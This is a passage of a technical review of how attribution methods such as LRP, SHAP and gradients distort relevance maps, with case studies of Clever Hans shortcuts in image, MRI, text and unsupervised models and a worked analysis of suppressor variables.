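After four layers, the relevance maps for "cat" and "dog" would look the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a chain of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. The same pattern then comes out at the bottom whatever relevance goes in at the top, and only its overall strength varies. The proof excludes some cases, such as those where two neurons' patterns have no inputs in common. This is why convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where each neuron receives input from only a small part of the image.

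Negative relevance can prevent the convergence. If one neuron passes on 2 and −1 times its relevance and the other passes on −1 and 2 times its relevance, the difference between their maps triples in every layer. This growth may help explain why rules that keep negative relevance tend to give noisier maps.

Sixt and colleagues checked the theory on 200 images per network, using two large ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a small six-layer network. In one test they made a map explaining the correct class and another explaining a random class, then compared the two by structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On one picture of a cat and a dog, the positive-only LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

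Another test replaced the relevance at a high layer with two different sets of random numbers, passed each set down the network, and measured how closely the results pointed in the same direction. All the methods with modified backward rules except plain LRP and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, even though it includes negative evidence. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50.

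DeepLIFT provides the best evidence for the proposed cause. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as it propagates them backward through the network. When Sixt and colleagues modified it to keep the two separate, it converged like the other methods.

A converged map, which no longer depends on the network's last layer, is poor evidence that the network does or doesn't use a shortcut. Suppose the lower layers respond strongly to a watermark but the last layer gives that response no weight. The map may still mark the watermark, which is a false alarm. If the last layer does use the watermark, the map can mark it correctly but can't show which class the watermark supports. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed this problem because the standard image collections show one object per picture, so nobody had reason to compare maps for two classes.

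Combining rules gives only partial protection. Sixt and colleagues tested a composite that used plain LRP in the final, fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the final layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but could not change the details within a region. On ResNet-50, the composite did not solve the problem even at the level of regions. Subtracting the map for the other classes makes class differences visible but does not remove the underlying convergence.

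*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* uses a different mixture of rules from the one Sixt and colleagues tested, so their result may not apply to that mixture. Its γ rule keeps some negative contributions but approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows, so how much the result applies depends on the value of γ.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) acknowledges these failures but notes that methods with modified backward rules have still detected spurious correlations. It proposes that their maps show the input information used in the decision rather than a score for each input. On that reading, a highlighted watermark is a reason to test whether the model relies on it, but the brightness of the highlight does not measure how much.

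### Randomising the model, and what the test can prove

The convergence argument builds on a test that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A model's parameters hold what it has learned, so a map that is useful for debugging should change when random numbers replace those parameters. The researchers randomised all layers at once, one layer at a time, or in a cascade from the output down. In a companion test, they compared maps from a model trained on shuffled labels with maps from a normally trained model.

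*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, cites a finding that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do not depend on the parameters or the training data. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that sets negative values to zero during the backward pass. After that finding, Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the two methods' maps identical for early layers. Even with the bug corrected, Guided Backpropagation and most of the LRP rules they tried failed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and the methods that leave gradients unmodified are sensitive to randomised parameters.

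Several developers of LRP objected to using the randomisation test to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the highest-scoring patches in 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and measured how the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, but the randomisation test gave roughly the reverse order.

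The randomisation test gives better scores to noisy maps. It compares maps using SSIM, which depends on how they vary together, and two maps of pure noise don't vary together at all. A method that returned random numbers without using the model would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient methods may score well partly for this reason.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should survive some randomisation, because part of the model is unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either. When they kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest, the lake and the grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed relevant. Strong signals also tend to remain strong. If two groups of neurons are equally large and one has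 activations at least ten times those of the other, their formula gives the weaker group about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomised neuron.

Networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, keep more of their original behaviour when a layer is randomised than networks without them. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. The researchers split the LRP map into the part that travelled through the skip connection and the part that went through the randomised weights. Only the second part changed much, and it was the smaller of the two. The map as a whole stayed nearly the same because the model still behaved much as before.

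They accept that changing the model should change the map, but conclude that the test can show whether there is an effect and should not be used to rank methods that pass. They also concede that their own occlusion test uses partly implausible images.

Other details of the test also affect the result. Binder and colleagues cite a finding that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test only if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that results depend on the task and the data. Even Guided Backpropagation passes in its experiments, which use pictures with more than one object so that the correct map has to pick out the object that determines the label.

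This reply weakens the randomisation test more than it weakens the argument of Sixt and colleagues. They left the network intact when they explained a random class instead of the correct one, so behaviour that survives randomisation cannot account for the similarity of the maps. Noise may have made the gradient methods look more sensitive to the class than they are, but it cannot explain why the positive-only rule gives a cat and a dog the same map. Practitioners can easily make the same comparison, without randomising a network, by explaining two classes on the same picture and seeing whether the map changes.

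### Inputs the model never saw

SHAP, LIME and occlusion tests replace features with a black patch or some other placeholder and observe the output. The altered images may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to them can be misleading. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, its prediction changes to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible.

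The errors are systematic, because the model classifies more scans as healthy as the masked area grows. An attribution method would find that masking each patch lowered the "tumour" score and would credit the patch with evidence it does not contain. If a patch held a hospital tag, the user would get a false warning that the model relies on the tag. Sarpong and Commey list this failure for occlusion, SHAP and LIME, and sensitivity to the reference for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, so changing methods may only replace one distortion with another.

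Missingness bias is the name for this skew. To measure it, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs (p′) and on clean ones (p):

bias = Σ over classes c of p′(c) · ln[p′(c) / p(c)]

If a model labels half of the clean scans "tumour" but only 10% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.1 · ln(0.2) + 0.9 · ln(1.8), or about 0.37. The bias depends only on the share of scans given each label. If masking changed every "tumour" to "healthy" and vice versa, each label would still apply to half of the scans, so the bias would be zero even though every prediction had changed.

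Earlier remedies fill the gaps with realistic content, retrain the model on masked inputs, or alter its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and apply a small correction, MCal, to its outputs. MCal replaces the class scores z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a vector of constants. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's original prediction on the unmasked input. The fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Since the bias varies with the amount of masking, they recommend a separate correction for each masking level.

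The MCal experiments covered eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for text and XGBoost, a decision-tree method, for tables. On one image dataset, MCal reduced the bias from 0.17 to 0.009. On one tabular dataset, it reduced the bias from 0.10 to 0.00002, while XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values raised it to 0.21. MCal often beat full retraining, though retraining did best on the brain scans. MCal did not reduce accuracy. With MCal, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest on the brain scans were also better at preserving the original prediction by themselves.

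These results are good for a method that takes so little compute, but they do not establish that the maps reveal shortcuts more reliably. The experiments measured class frequencies, accuracy and the effects of masking, but none tested whether the corrected maps would reveal a deliberately added spurious feature. An explanation of the corrected model also applies to the original only as far as the two behave alike, so a hospital that audits one and deploys the other could miss a problem. People can manipulate explanations on purpose, so a map from a model's developer that shows no problems is weak evidence that the model is sound.

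LRP avoids this problem when it produces a map because it runs on the unaltered image. The problem returns when researchers evaluate the map by deleting features.

### Preferred words and positions

*Explanation Bias is a Product* measures how far attributions for text favour certain words or positions by using a task with nothing to learn. In one version, each input is a random sequence of 20 commas and full stops with a random label. The researchers trained two language models on this data, BERT and the more recent ModernBERT, ten times each with different random seeds. The models performed at chance level, as expected. The researchers then recorded which token got the highest attribution score in each test input. Without any bias, each of the 20 positions would get the highest score equally often.

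The plain gradient strongly favoured certain positions, above all the start of the text in ModernBERT. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum, these are the position biases for the comma and full-stop data:

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |

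Bias towards particular tokens was much weaker on these data, at 0.10 or less for the same methods. It was stronger in a version with 18 different punctuation marks, where it reached 0.34 for the gradient on BERT and 0.56 on ModernBERT. On average, ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three artificial datasets and the same amount on the third, but more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

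The study attributes the bias to the methods, partly because different methods give different results on the same model. This shows that some methods add their own bias, but not how much of the gradient's emphasis on the first token is an error. A model that has learned nothing useful may still respond more to the first token than to the others, in which case the gradient correctly highlights it. Two standard faithfulness measures could not settle this because their scores were near zero for every method.

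A second experiment used models that had learned their task. Each input contained three sentences, which either all expressed a causal relation or all did not, and every set of three appeared in all six orders. BERT and ModernBERT both reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) above 0.98. If position did not matter, the top-scoring word would fall equally often in the first, second and third sentence. For BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the last, especially when no causal relation was present. The biases were mostly smaller than on the random data but still depended on the attribution method. For ModernBERT on causal texts, Partition SHAP had a bias of 0.11 and LIME 0.01.

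An attribution method that favours certain positions makes bias harder to detect, because many textual shortcuts sit in fixed places, such as a hospital's name at the top of every report. If the method favours the first few words whether or not the model relies on them, high relevance on the name is weak evidence that the model uses it. Moving the name further down the same report and comparing the two relevance maps would help to show whether the relevance is due to the name or its position.

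### LRP in transformers

The study of text models did not include LRP, which needs additional rules for transformers, the architecture behind BERT and most current language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses attention to set how much each token draws on the others. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the network also needs a position encoding, a separate signal that marks each token's position.

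Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, found that earlier LRP methods for transformers assigned no relevance to this signal. In some transformers, the network simply adds a position vector P to the embedding E at the start. LRP ought then to divide the relevance of the sum between the two:

R(P) = P · R(E + P) / (E + P + ε)

If an entry of the embedding is 3 and the matching entry of the position vector is 1, a quarter of the relevance goes to the position vector, which absorbs it as a constant term would. A method that counts only the embedding's share loses that quarter, so the relevances no longer add up to the score.

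Many newer models, including the LLaMA family, instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on the token's position. Because this happens in every layer, Bakish and colleagues collect position relevance layer by layer and add it to the token's own relevance. Their method, PA-LRP, builds on AttnLRP, a 2024 method that they regard as the previous state of the art.

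In deletion-style tests on LLaMA-2 7B, trained to classify film reviews, PA-LRP scored 0.796 on one measure, where higher is better, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP and 0.771 for position relevance alone. With LLaMA-3 8B on multiple-choice questions, position relevance alone scored 0.374, slightly better than AttnLRP's 0.365. On longer Wikipedia texts, PA-LRP gained only about 0.5%. For image transformers, PA-LRP improved the score by 4 points on average when the researchers masked the least relevant parts first, but it was slightly worse than AttnLRP in half the cases when they masked the most relevant parts first.

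The new maps reportedly cover objects more completely and match hand-drawn outlines better, but it is unclear whether this helps to find shortcuts.

Bakish and colleagues prove that PA-LRP's rules for rotary encoding conserve relevance, but the final map adds up only the positive contributions. A token's score therefore omits any evidence against the prediction, and the scores need not add up to the output. The map also combines the relevance of a word with the relevance of its position, which hides whether the model responded to the word or to its place in the text. The version that shows position relevance alone may be more useful for this. For example, if a model has learned that reports with a certain word in the first line come from a particular hospital, a high combined score for the word does not show that its position matters, but a separate position score might.

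## Learned shortcuts that relevance maps have exposed

Despite these distortions, relevance maps have led researchers to shortcuts that nobody had suspected. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) argues that watching a model's outputs is not enough to find such shortcuts, because nobody can test every possible variation of the input. Relevance maps don't require researchers to guess the shortcut in advance, whereas methods that measure a model's response to a chosen concept, such as stripes, only work if someone thinks of the concept first.

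### The source tag on horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes a statistical summary of the edges in small patches of a picture and applies a linear classifier to that summary. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL pictures. They seemed equally good at recognizing horses, with average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

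In the LRP maps, the network's relevance fell on the horse and rider, while on some pictures most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance fell on a copyright tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. The researchers then found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures, in both the training and the test set. The tagged pictures all came from one online collection of horse photographs. The benchmark had been widely used for almost a decade, apparently without anyone noticing the tags.

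To test the suspicion, the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture that the Fisher vector classifier had recognised. The classifier no longer found a horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared, and the rest of the map stayed the same. The researchers also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, in which the classifier correctly found no horse until they added the tag. The deep network served as a control. Removing the tag from a horse picture left its prediction virtually unchanged, so the edit had not damaged the horse itself.

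These edits, rather than the map, established that the classifier relied on the tag. Without the tag, the classifier failed to recognise that particular horse, and with the tag pasted in, it answered "horse" for a picture that contained none. The published examples are few, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared test pictures with and without the tag across the whole class. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both. In 2026, researchers asked whether LRP might mark such a conspicuous tag in any model, but that question concerns the map and does not affect the evidence from the edits.

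Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the shortcut partly to the classifier's design. The classifier summarises eight regions of the picture separately (the whole, three strips and four quarters), so it can easily learn to detect a certain pattern of edges in one corner. The network had also been trained on a much larger and more varied set of animal images from ImageNet.

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined the PASCAL horse images with maps that also show how certain each relevance score is. Relevance was highly certain on the watermark in one image and on the rider in another. It is therefore unlikely to be random noise, but this does not replace testing the model with the watermark removed.

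### Spectral relevance analysis

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, and people may overlook a pattern they do not expect. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole class into groups:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. The researchers used a grid of 20 × 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
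3. Link each map to the few maps that resemble it most.
4. Use the pattern of links to estimate how many groups there are, and assign each map to one.
5. Look at the pictures in each group and work out what they have in common.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W. An entry of W is 1 if two maps are linked and 0 if they aren't, and the diagonal of D gives the number of links each map has. The eigenvalues of L describe how well the links connect the maps. None is negative, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them.

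Suppose there are three maps with relevance on a tag and three with relevance on a horse, and each map has links to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If one tag map also has a link to one horse map, they become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still indicates two groups. This jump is the eigengap. (Lapuschkin and colleagues use a rescaled version of L so that they can compare classes with different numbers of pictures.)

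When the researchers clustered the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horses, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. One group of maps had relevance on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. Two groups had relevance on the tag, one for portrait pictures and one for landscape pictures, probably because shrinking them to the same square puts the tag in different cells. When the researchers clustered the photographs instead of the maps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group. The tag covers too few pixels to affect how similar two photographs are, but it can dominate a relevance map.

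SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had looked like the sound model in the horse comparison. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. Around aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network had learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Relevance along the border of a single map is easy to dismiss as noise, but clustering reveals that it keeps recurring in the same place, which noise would not do.

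Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This confirmation matters because the network's maps used the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1, one of the settings that converged in the tests by Sixt and colleagues.

In the last step, a person still has to judge which group of maps shows a proper way to recognise a horse, because the algorithm groups them only by where the relevance falls.

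### From 20 classes to 1,000

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* extends SpRAy to ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are too many for anyone to compare eigenvalues by hand. The extended version gives each class a separability score, which is high if the class's groups of maps lie far apart compared with the spread within each group. People inspect the highest-scoring classes first.

The researchers first tried a method that looks for outliers among a network's internal activations rather than its relevance maps. It was designed to catch backdoors, which are triggers that an attacker adds to training pictures along with a false label, and it identified these pictures perfectly. But it did hardly better than guessing when the same small grey patch appeared on a quarter of the correctly labelled aeroplanes. A Clever Hans cue appears alongside real evidence for the class, so the pictures that contain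 it don't stand out much.

With SpRAy, the researchers found suspicious groups in several ImageNet classes for the network VGG-16:

- Garbage truck: a watermark in the lower left corner.
- Carton: large Chinese characters across the middle, and a small watermark in Latin script that also appears in other classes.
- Stole: the heads of the mannequins wearing the stoles.
- Laptop: nearly identical computer-generated pictures of a laptop lid on a white background.
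- Mountain bike: a grey border with a watermark.
- Jigsaw puzzle: the outlines of the puzzle pieces.

The researchers then added some of these features to every picture in a test set of 100 classes. Accuracy collapsed with the jigsaw pattern and clearly fell with the Chinese characters, but the garbage truck watermark made little difference. The researchers call the watermark result somewhat surprising, since LRP had given the watermark high relevance.

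The watermark may not be a shortcut, but the test is not conclusive. Adding the watermark to other pictures shows whether it can make the network misclassify them as garbage trucks. The watermark may still help the network recognise real garbage trucks, and testing that would require removing it from their pictures.

The separability score is also an imperfect guide to which classes contain a suspicious cue. The researchers judged by eye the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random ones. The ranking agreed well with their judgement among the top 20 but was close to random in the other two groups, and some of the lowest-scoring classes also contained a suspicious cue.

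One test with handwritten digits used ten networks, each trained on data in which a fifth of the examples of one digit had a distinctive colour. SpRAy revealed most of the colour shortcuts. However, one network had a score close to zero even though it often misclassified coloured digits as an 8. Another had a high score for the digit 1, although colour affected its predictions comparatively little.

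### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's scans

The blue bands around the aeroplanes came from preparing the pictures for the network, and medical images need much more preparation. Before classifying MRI scans, researchers often use software to blank out the skull and everything else outside the brain, a step called skull-stripping. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) suspected that the sharp edge this step creates between the brain and the black background is an artificial cue.

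They selected 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. All scans of the same person went into the same part of the data, so that a network could not gain by recognising individuals. The researchers prepared the scans in eight ways, with or without the skull, and either with the original grey values or in one of three black-and-white versions. These versions turn every point above a brightness threshold white and the rest black, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter but preserves shapes. For each preparation, the researchers trained the same small network up to 30 times with different data splits and starting weights. The mean accuracies were as follows:

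| Image values | With skull | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey values | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

(The figure of 62.5% is the average of the sensitivity and specificity.)

Tinauer and colleagues found that skull-stripping raised accuracy by more than 10 points on the original images. Converting the stripped scans to black and white lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points. In the LRP maps, relevance was concentrated at the edge of the brain. The maps for stripped black-and-white scans had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 with those for stripped grey-value scans, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for the maps of scans with the skull. They conclude that the networks rely mainly on the brain's volume and outline rather than its tissue texture,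 and call this a Clever Hans effect.

They also say that performance was stable across the preparations, which is only partly true. They compared the network for stripped grey-value scans with the other seven in 600 statistical tests, and 120 differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Only 20 of these involved the stripped black-and-white scans or the high-threshold scans with the skull, so the other 100 must come from the remaining three preparations, all of which kept the skull.

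This evidence of reliance is less direct than that from the horse pictures. Each accuracy comes from a network trained on a different kind of image, so the accuracies show that shape is enough to classify the scans, but not that the grey-value network ignored texture. A more direct test would alter the brain's outline in a scan and give the altered scan to the same trained network. The maps also used the positive-only rule (α = 1, β = 0), which can make a map nearly independent of a network's last layers. Some of the relevance at the edge may therefore reflect the strong contrast there.

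### Models trained without task labels

Many systems now build on a general-purpose model that someone else trained without labels for the task. A shortcut in that model can affect every system built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts in models that turn each picture x into a list of numbers Φ(x). They measured how similar two pictures are by multiplying the matching entries of their lists and adding the products.

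An extension of LRP called BiLRP divides this similarity among pairs of features, one from each picture:

BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every relevance score in the first map by every score in the second. Suppose one entry in the list is 2 for one X-ray and 3 for another, and each value comes entirely from that X-ray's printed label. That entry adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the similarity, and BiLRP assigns the 6 to the pair of labels.

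Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. They combined chest X-rays from two collections, one of which contained only COVID-negative images. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy on the test set. It was right about every image from the all-negative collection, but it flagged 40% of the negative images from the mixed collection (10 of 25) as COVID-19. In pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, BiLRP traced the similarity to text annotations that both images contained. The false positives are consistent with the classifier relying on such annotations, but they do not prove it, because the two collections may differ in many other ways.

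There is better evidence of a learned shortcut for trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues examined three general-purpose models, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. CLIP learned to match pictures with text from the internet, while the other two learned to recognise altered versions of the same picture. The researchers explained the similarity between two pictures of garbage trucks with the same logo in the corner, then measured how well the models classified trucks after adding the logo to every picture.

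| Model | Where BiLRP put the relevance | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with added logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Logo | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | Truck | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | Truck | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with labels | (no map reported) | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Here the maps correctly distinguished the model that relied on the logo from two that did not. This is stronger evidence than a single detection because the maps could have wrongly flagged either of the other two models, but it covers only one logo and three models. The small drop for the network trained with labels agrees with the earlier finding that the garbage truck watermark barely affected VGG-16.

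All three general-purpose models also focused on people in pictures of fish. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only pictures that contained people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins and from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR. The network trained with labels also lost 2 points, so pictures with people may be slightly harder to classify in general.

### Conditions for success

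Most of these shortcuts involved a visible object or pattern in a definite place. In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) measured how closely maps match such a cue in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which most blond people are women. A network trained to recognise blond hair on these portraits can learn to use gender instead. They outlined the hair and the face in each portrait with segmentation software, then compared each outlined region with the area that Grad-CAM highlighted most strongly. They scored each comparison by dividing the overlap by the total area the two regions covered. For example, a highlighted area of 100 pixels and a face of 150 pixels that share 75 pixels would score 75/175, or 0.43.

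The maps of biased networks overlapped more with the face than with the hair. This is only suggestive, because a face shows more than gender and Marani and colleagues chose the cut-off for highlighting by eye. Several existing programs search for groups of pictures on which a model fails, and they did as well or better when they analysed only the highlighted areas. The precision of one of them, Bias-to-Text, rose from 64% to 70% on CelebA. The researchers acknowledge that their method will not detect cues spread over the whole picture.

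A shortcut that is unclear in a pixel map can sometimes be seen in a map of different features. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a program that finds defective products by comparing photographs with pictures of flawless ones. In the pixel maps, most of the relevance fell on the defects, but some was scattered over the background. They then recalculated the relevance for spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to a picture, and found that the scattered relevance came mostly from the finest patterns. When they switched to a resizing method that smooths out fine detail, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%.

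The inspected pictures must also contain the cue. SpRAy could find the horse tag because the test pictures contained it about as often as the training pictures did.

Finally, someone has to recognise the cue as spurious, which was easy for a copyright tag. In the ImageNet class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups of maps came from valid pictures of trunks, while the third had relevance on men's bare upper bodies. The researchers had to judge for themselves that this was a shortcut, because the score could not show it. Context can be equally ambiguous. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water below them, which works for most photographs and might seem reasonable. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it on a picture of a shipwreck on land, the classifier's output was strongly against "boat", and it labelled the picture "aeroplane".

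The brain scans are harder to judge. Alzheimer's disease shrinks parts of the brain, and doctors use volume loss as a marker, so a network that relies on the brain's outline may be using real signs of the disease. But the outline in a skull-stripped scan also depends on the software that removed the skull, and a bright line along the brain's edge in a relevance map doesn't show whether the network is using signs of the disease or effects of the software.

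## Features that help a model without being informative

The shortcuts in the previous section predicted the label, at least in the data the models learned from. A model can also rely on a feature that has no association with the label, because it helps the model use another feature better. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age. Suppose it is 120 for a 30-year-old and 140 for a 70-year-old. A reading of 140 is then high for the younger patient and normal for the older one. A model can allow for this by subtracting the normal value, 105 + 0.5 × age, which gives the two patients scores of 20 and 0. This model will diagnose the disease better than one that uses only the reading, although age alone would not help with the diagnosis.

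Age is therefore a suppressor variable. Lighting can also be one in photographs if the model uses the background to correct the brightness of the object. Suppression is one possible reason why relevance maps mark watermarks.

The statistical association property (SAP) rules out marking such features. An attribution method has the property if, for every feature xⱼ and target y,

the score of xⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are not statistically independent.

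A method with the SAP may leave informative features unmarked, and a method that never marked any feature would also have the property. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the SAP necessary but not sufficient.

### Two worked examples

Haufe and colleagues use two small classification problems to show how suppression works. In Example A, the class Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

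X₁ = Y + noise₁
X₂ = noise₂

Only X₁ contains the class. The two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

w₁ = α, w₂ = −α · c · s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c · s₁/s₂)²)

The factor α only scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, c · s₁/s₂ is 1.012 and the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. The uninformative feature's weight is slightly larger in magnitude.

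The negative weight makes sense because the noise terms tend to rise and fall together. If X₂ is high, the noise in X₁ is probably high too, so the classifier subtracts it. A classifier that used only X₂ would be right 50% of the time, which is chance. One that used only X₁ would be right 87% of the time, and the best classifier, which uses both, is right 97%.

The imbalance can be much larger. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses noise variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, which makes the suppressor's weight more than twice that of the informative feature. Looking only at the top-ranked features therefore does not solve the problem.

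In Example B, X₁ = Y − X₂, and X₂ is again independent of Y. The best weights are both 1, since X₁ + X₂ = Y. The classifier removes all the noise, whereas in Example A some remains because the two noise terms are not perfectly correlated.

The examples also differ in cause and effect. In Example B, X₂ helps to produce X₁. If X₂ rises by 1 in the real world, X₁ falls by 1 and the output stays the same. But if someone edits only the recorded value of X₂, raising it by 1, the output rises by 1. Whether the model relies on X₂ therefore depends on which kind of change is meant. In Example A, X₂ can change without a matching change in X₁, so it can affect the output, though never in a way that follows the true class.

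### Which methods mark the suppressor

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so it gives X₂ a nonzero score in both examples. Haufe and colleagues say that LRP also reduces to the weights. More exactly, LRP multiplies each weight by the feature's value, or by the feature's distance from a chosen root point, so the suppressor gets a nonzero score unless that factor is zero.

Suppose an input in Example A belongs to class +1, but noise has pushed X₁ down to −0.2, and X₂ is −1. The score is 0.70 × (−0.2) + (−0.71) × (−1) = 0.57, so the classifier gets the class right. In the LRP map, the informative feature X₁ has a relevance of −0.14 and the suppressor X₂ has 0.71, so all the evidence for the class appears to come from X₂, even though X₂ contains no information about the class.

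This is an unusual input, but the suppressor gets about a third of the total relevance on average, ignoring signs. Other methods give similar results for Example A:

| Method | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| LRP, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, with zero as the reference | 0.70 · x₁ | −0.71 · x₂ |
| Rise in mean squared error after setting the weight to 0 | 1.02 | 0.25 |
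| Rise in mean squared error after shuffling the feature's values | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 0.91 | 0 |

The third row is a simple version of the deletion test, which gives higher scores to maps that mark suppressors. Wilming and colleagues show that LIME's scores are roughly proportional to the weights, and that counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would alter the decision, also change the suppressor. In the blood pressure example, a 30-year-old might learn from such an explanation that the model would classify them as healthy if they were 70, which is true of the model but useless as medical advice.

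Taking correlations into account is not enough by itself to avoid the problem. The version of SHAP that fills in likely values for missing features halves the suppressor's direct score but adds a term that depends on X₁.

A few methods give X₂ a score of zero. The best known is Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For X₂ this is 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5, where 0.506 is the covariance of the two features and 0.5 is the variance of X₂, and the two terms cancel. FIRM measures how much the model's average output changes with the value of a feature across the data. It also gives X₂ a score of zero, because the classifier subtracts the shared noise and its output no longer varies with X₂. These methods all use the statistics of the training data, which a method that has access only to the model cannot do.

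### Why detection and informativeness conflict

Example A lets us prove that detection (marking any spurious feature the model relies on) conflicts with informativeness (marking only features associated with the target). The proof applies to any attribution method whose scores depend only on the trained model and a single input.

1. Train the best classifier on the data of Example A. Its weights are 0.70 and −0.71, and X₂ is independent of the class.
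2. Make a second dataset in which the noise terms have the same variances but are uncorrelated, and X₂ = −0.632 · Y + noise₂. X₂ could be the X-ray exposure from the earlier example, which predicts the disease only because of one hospital's settings.
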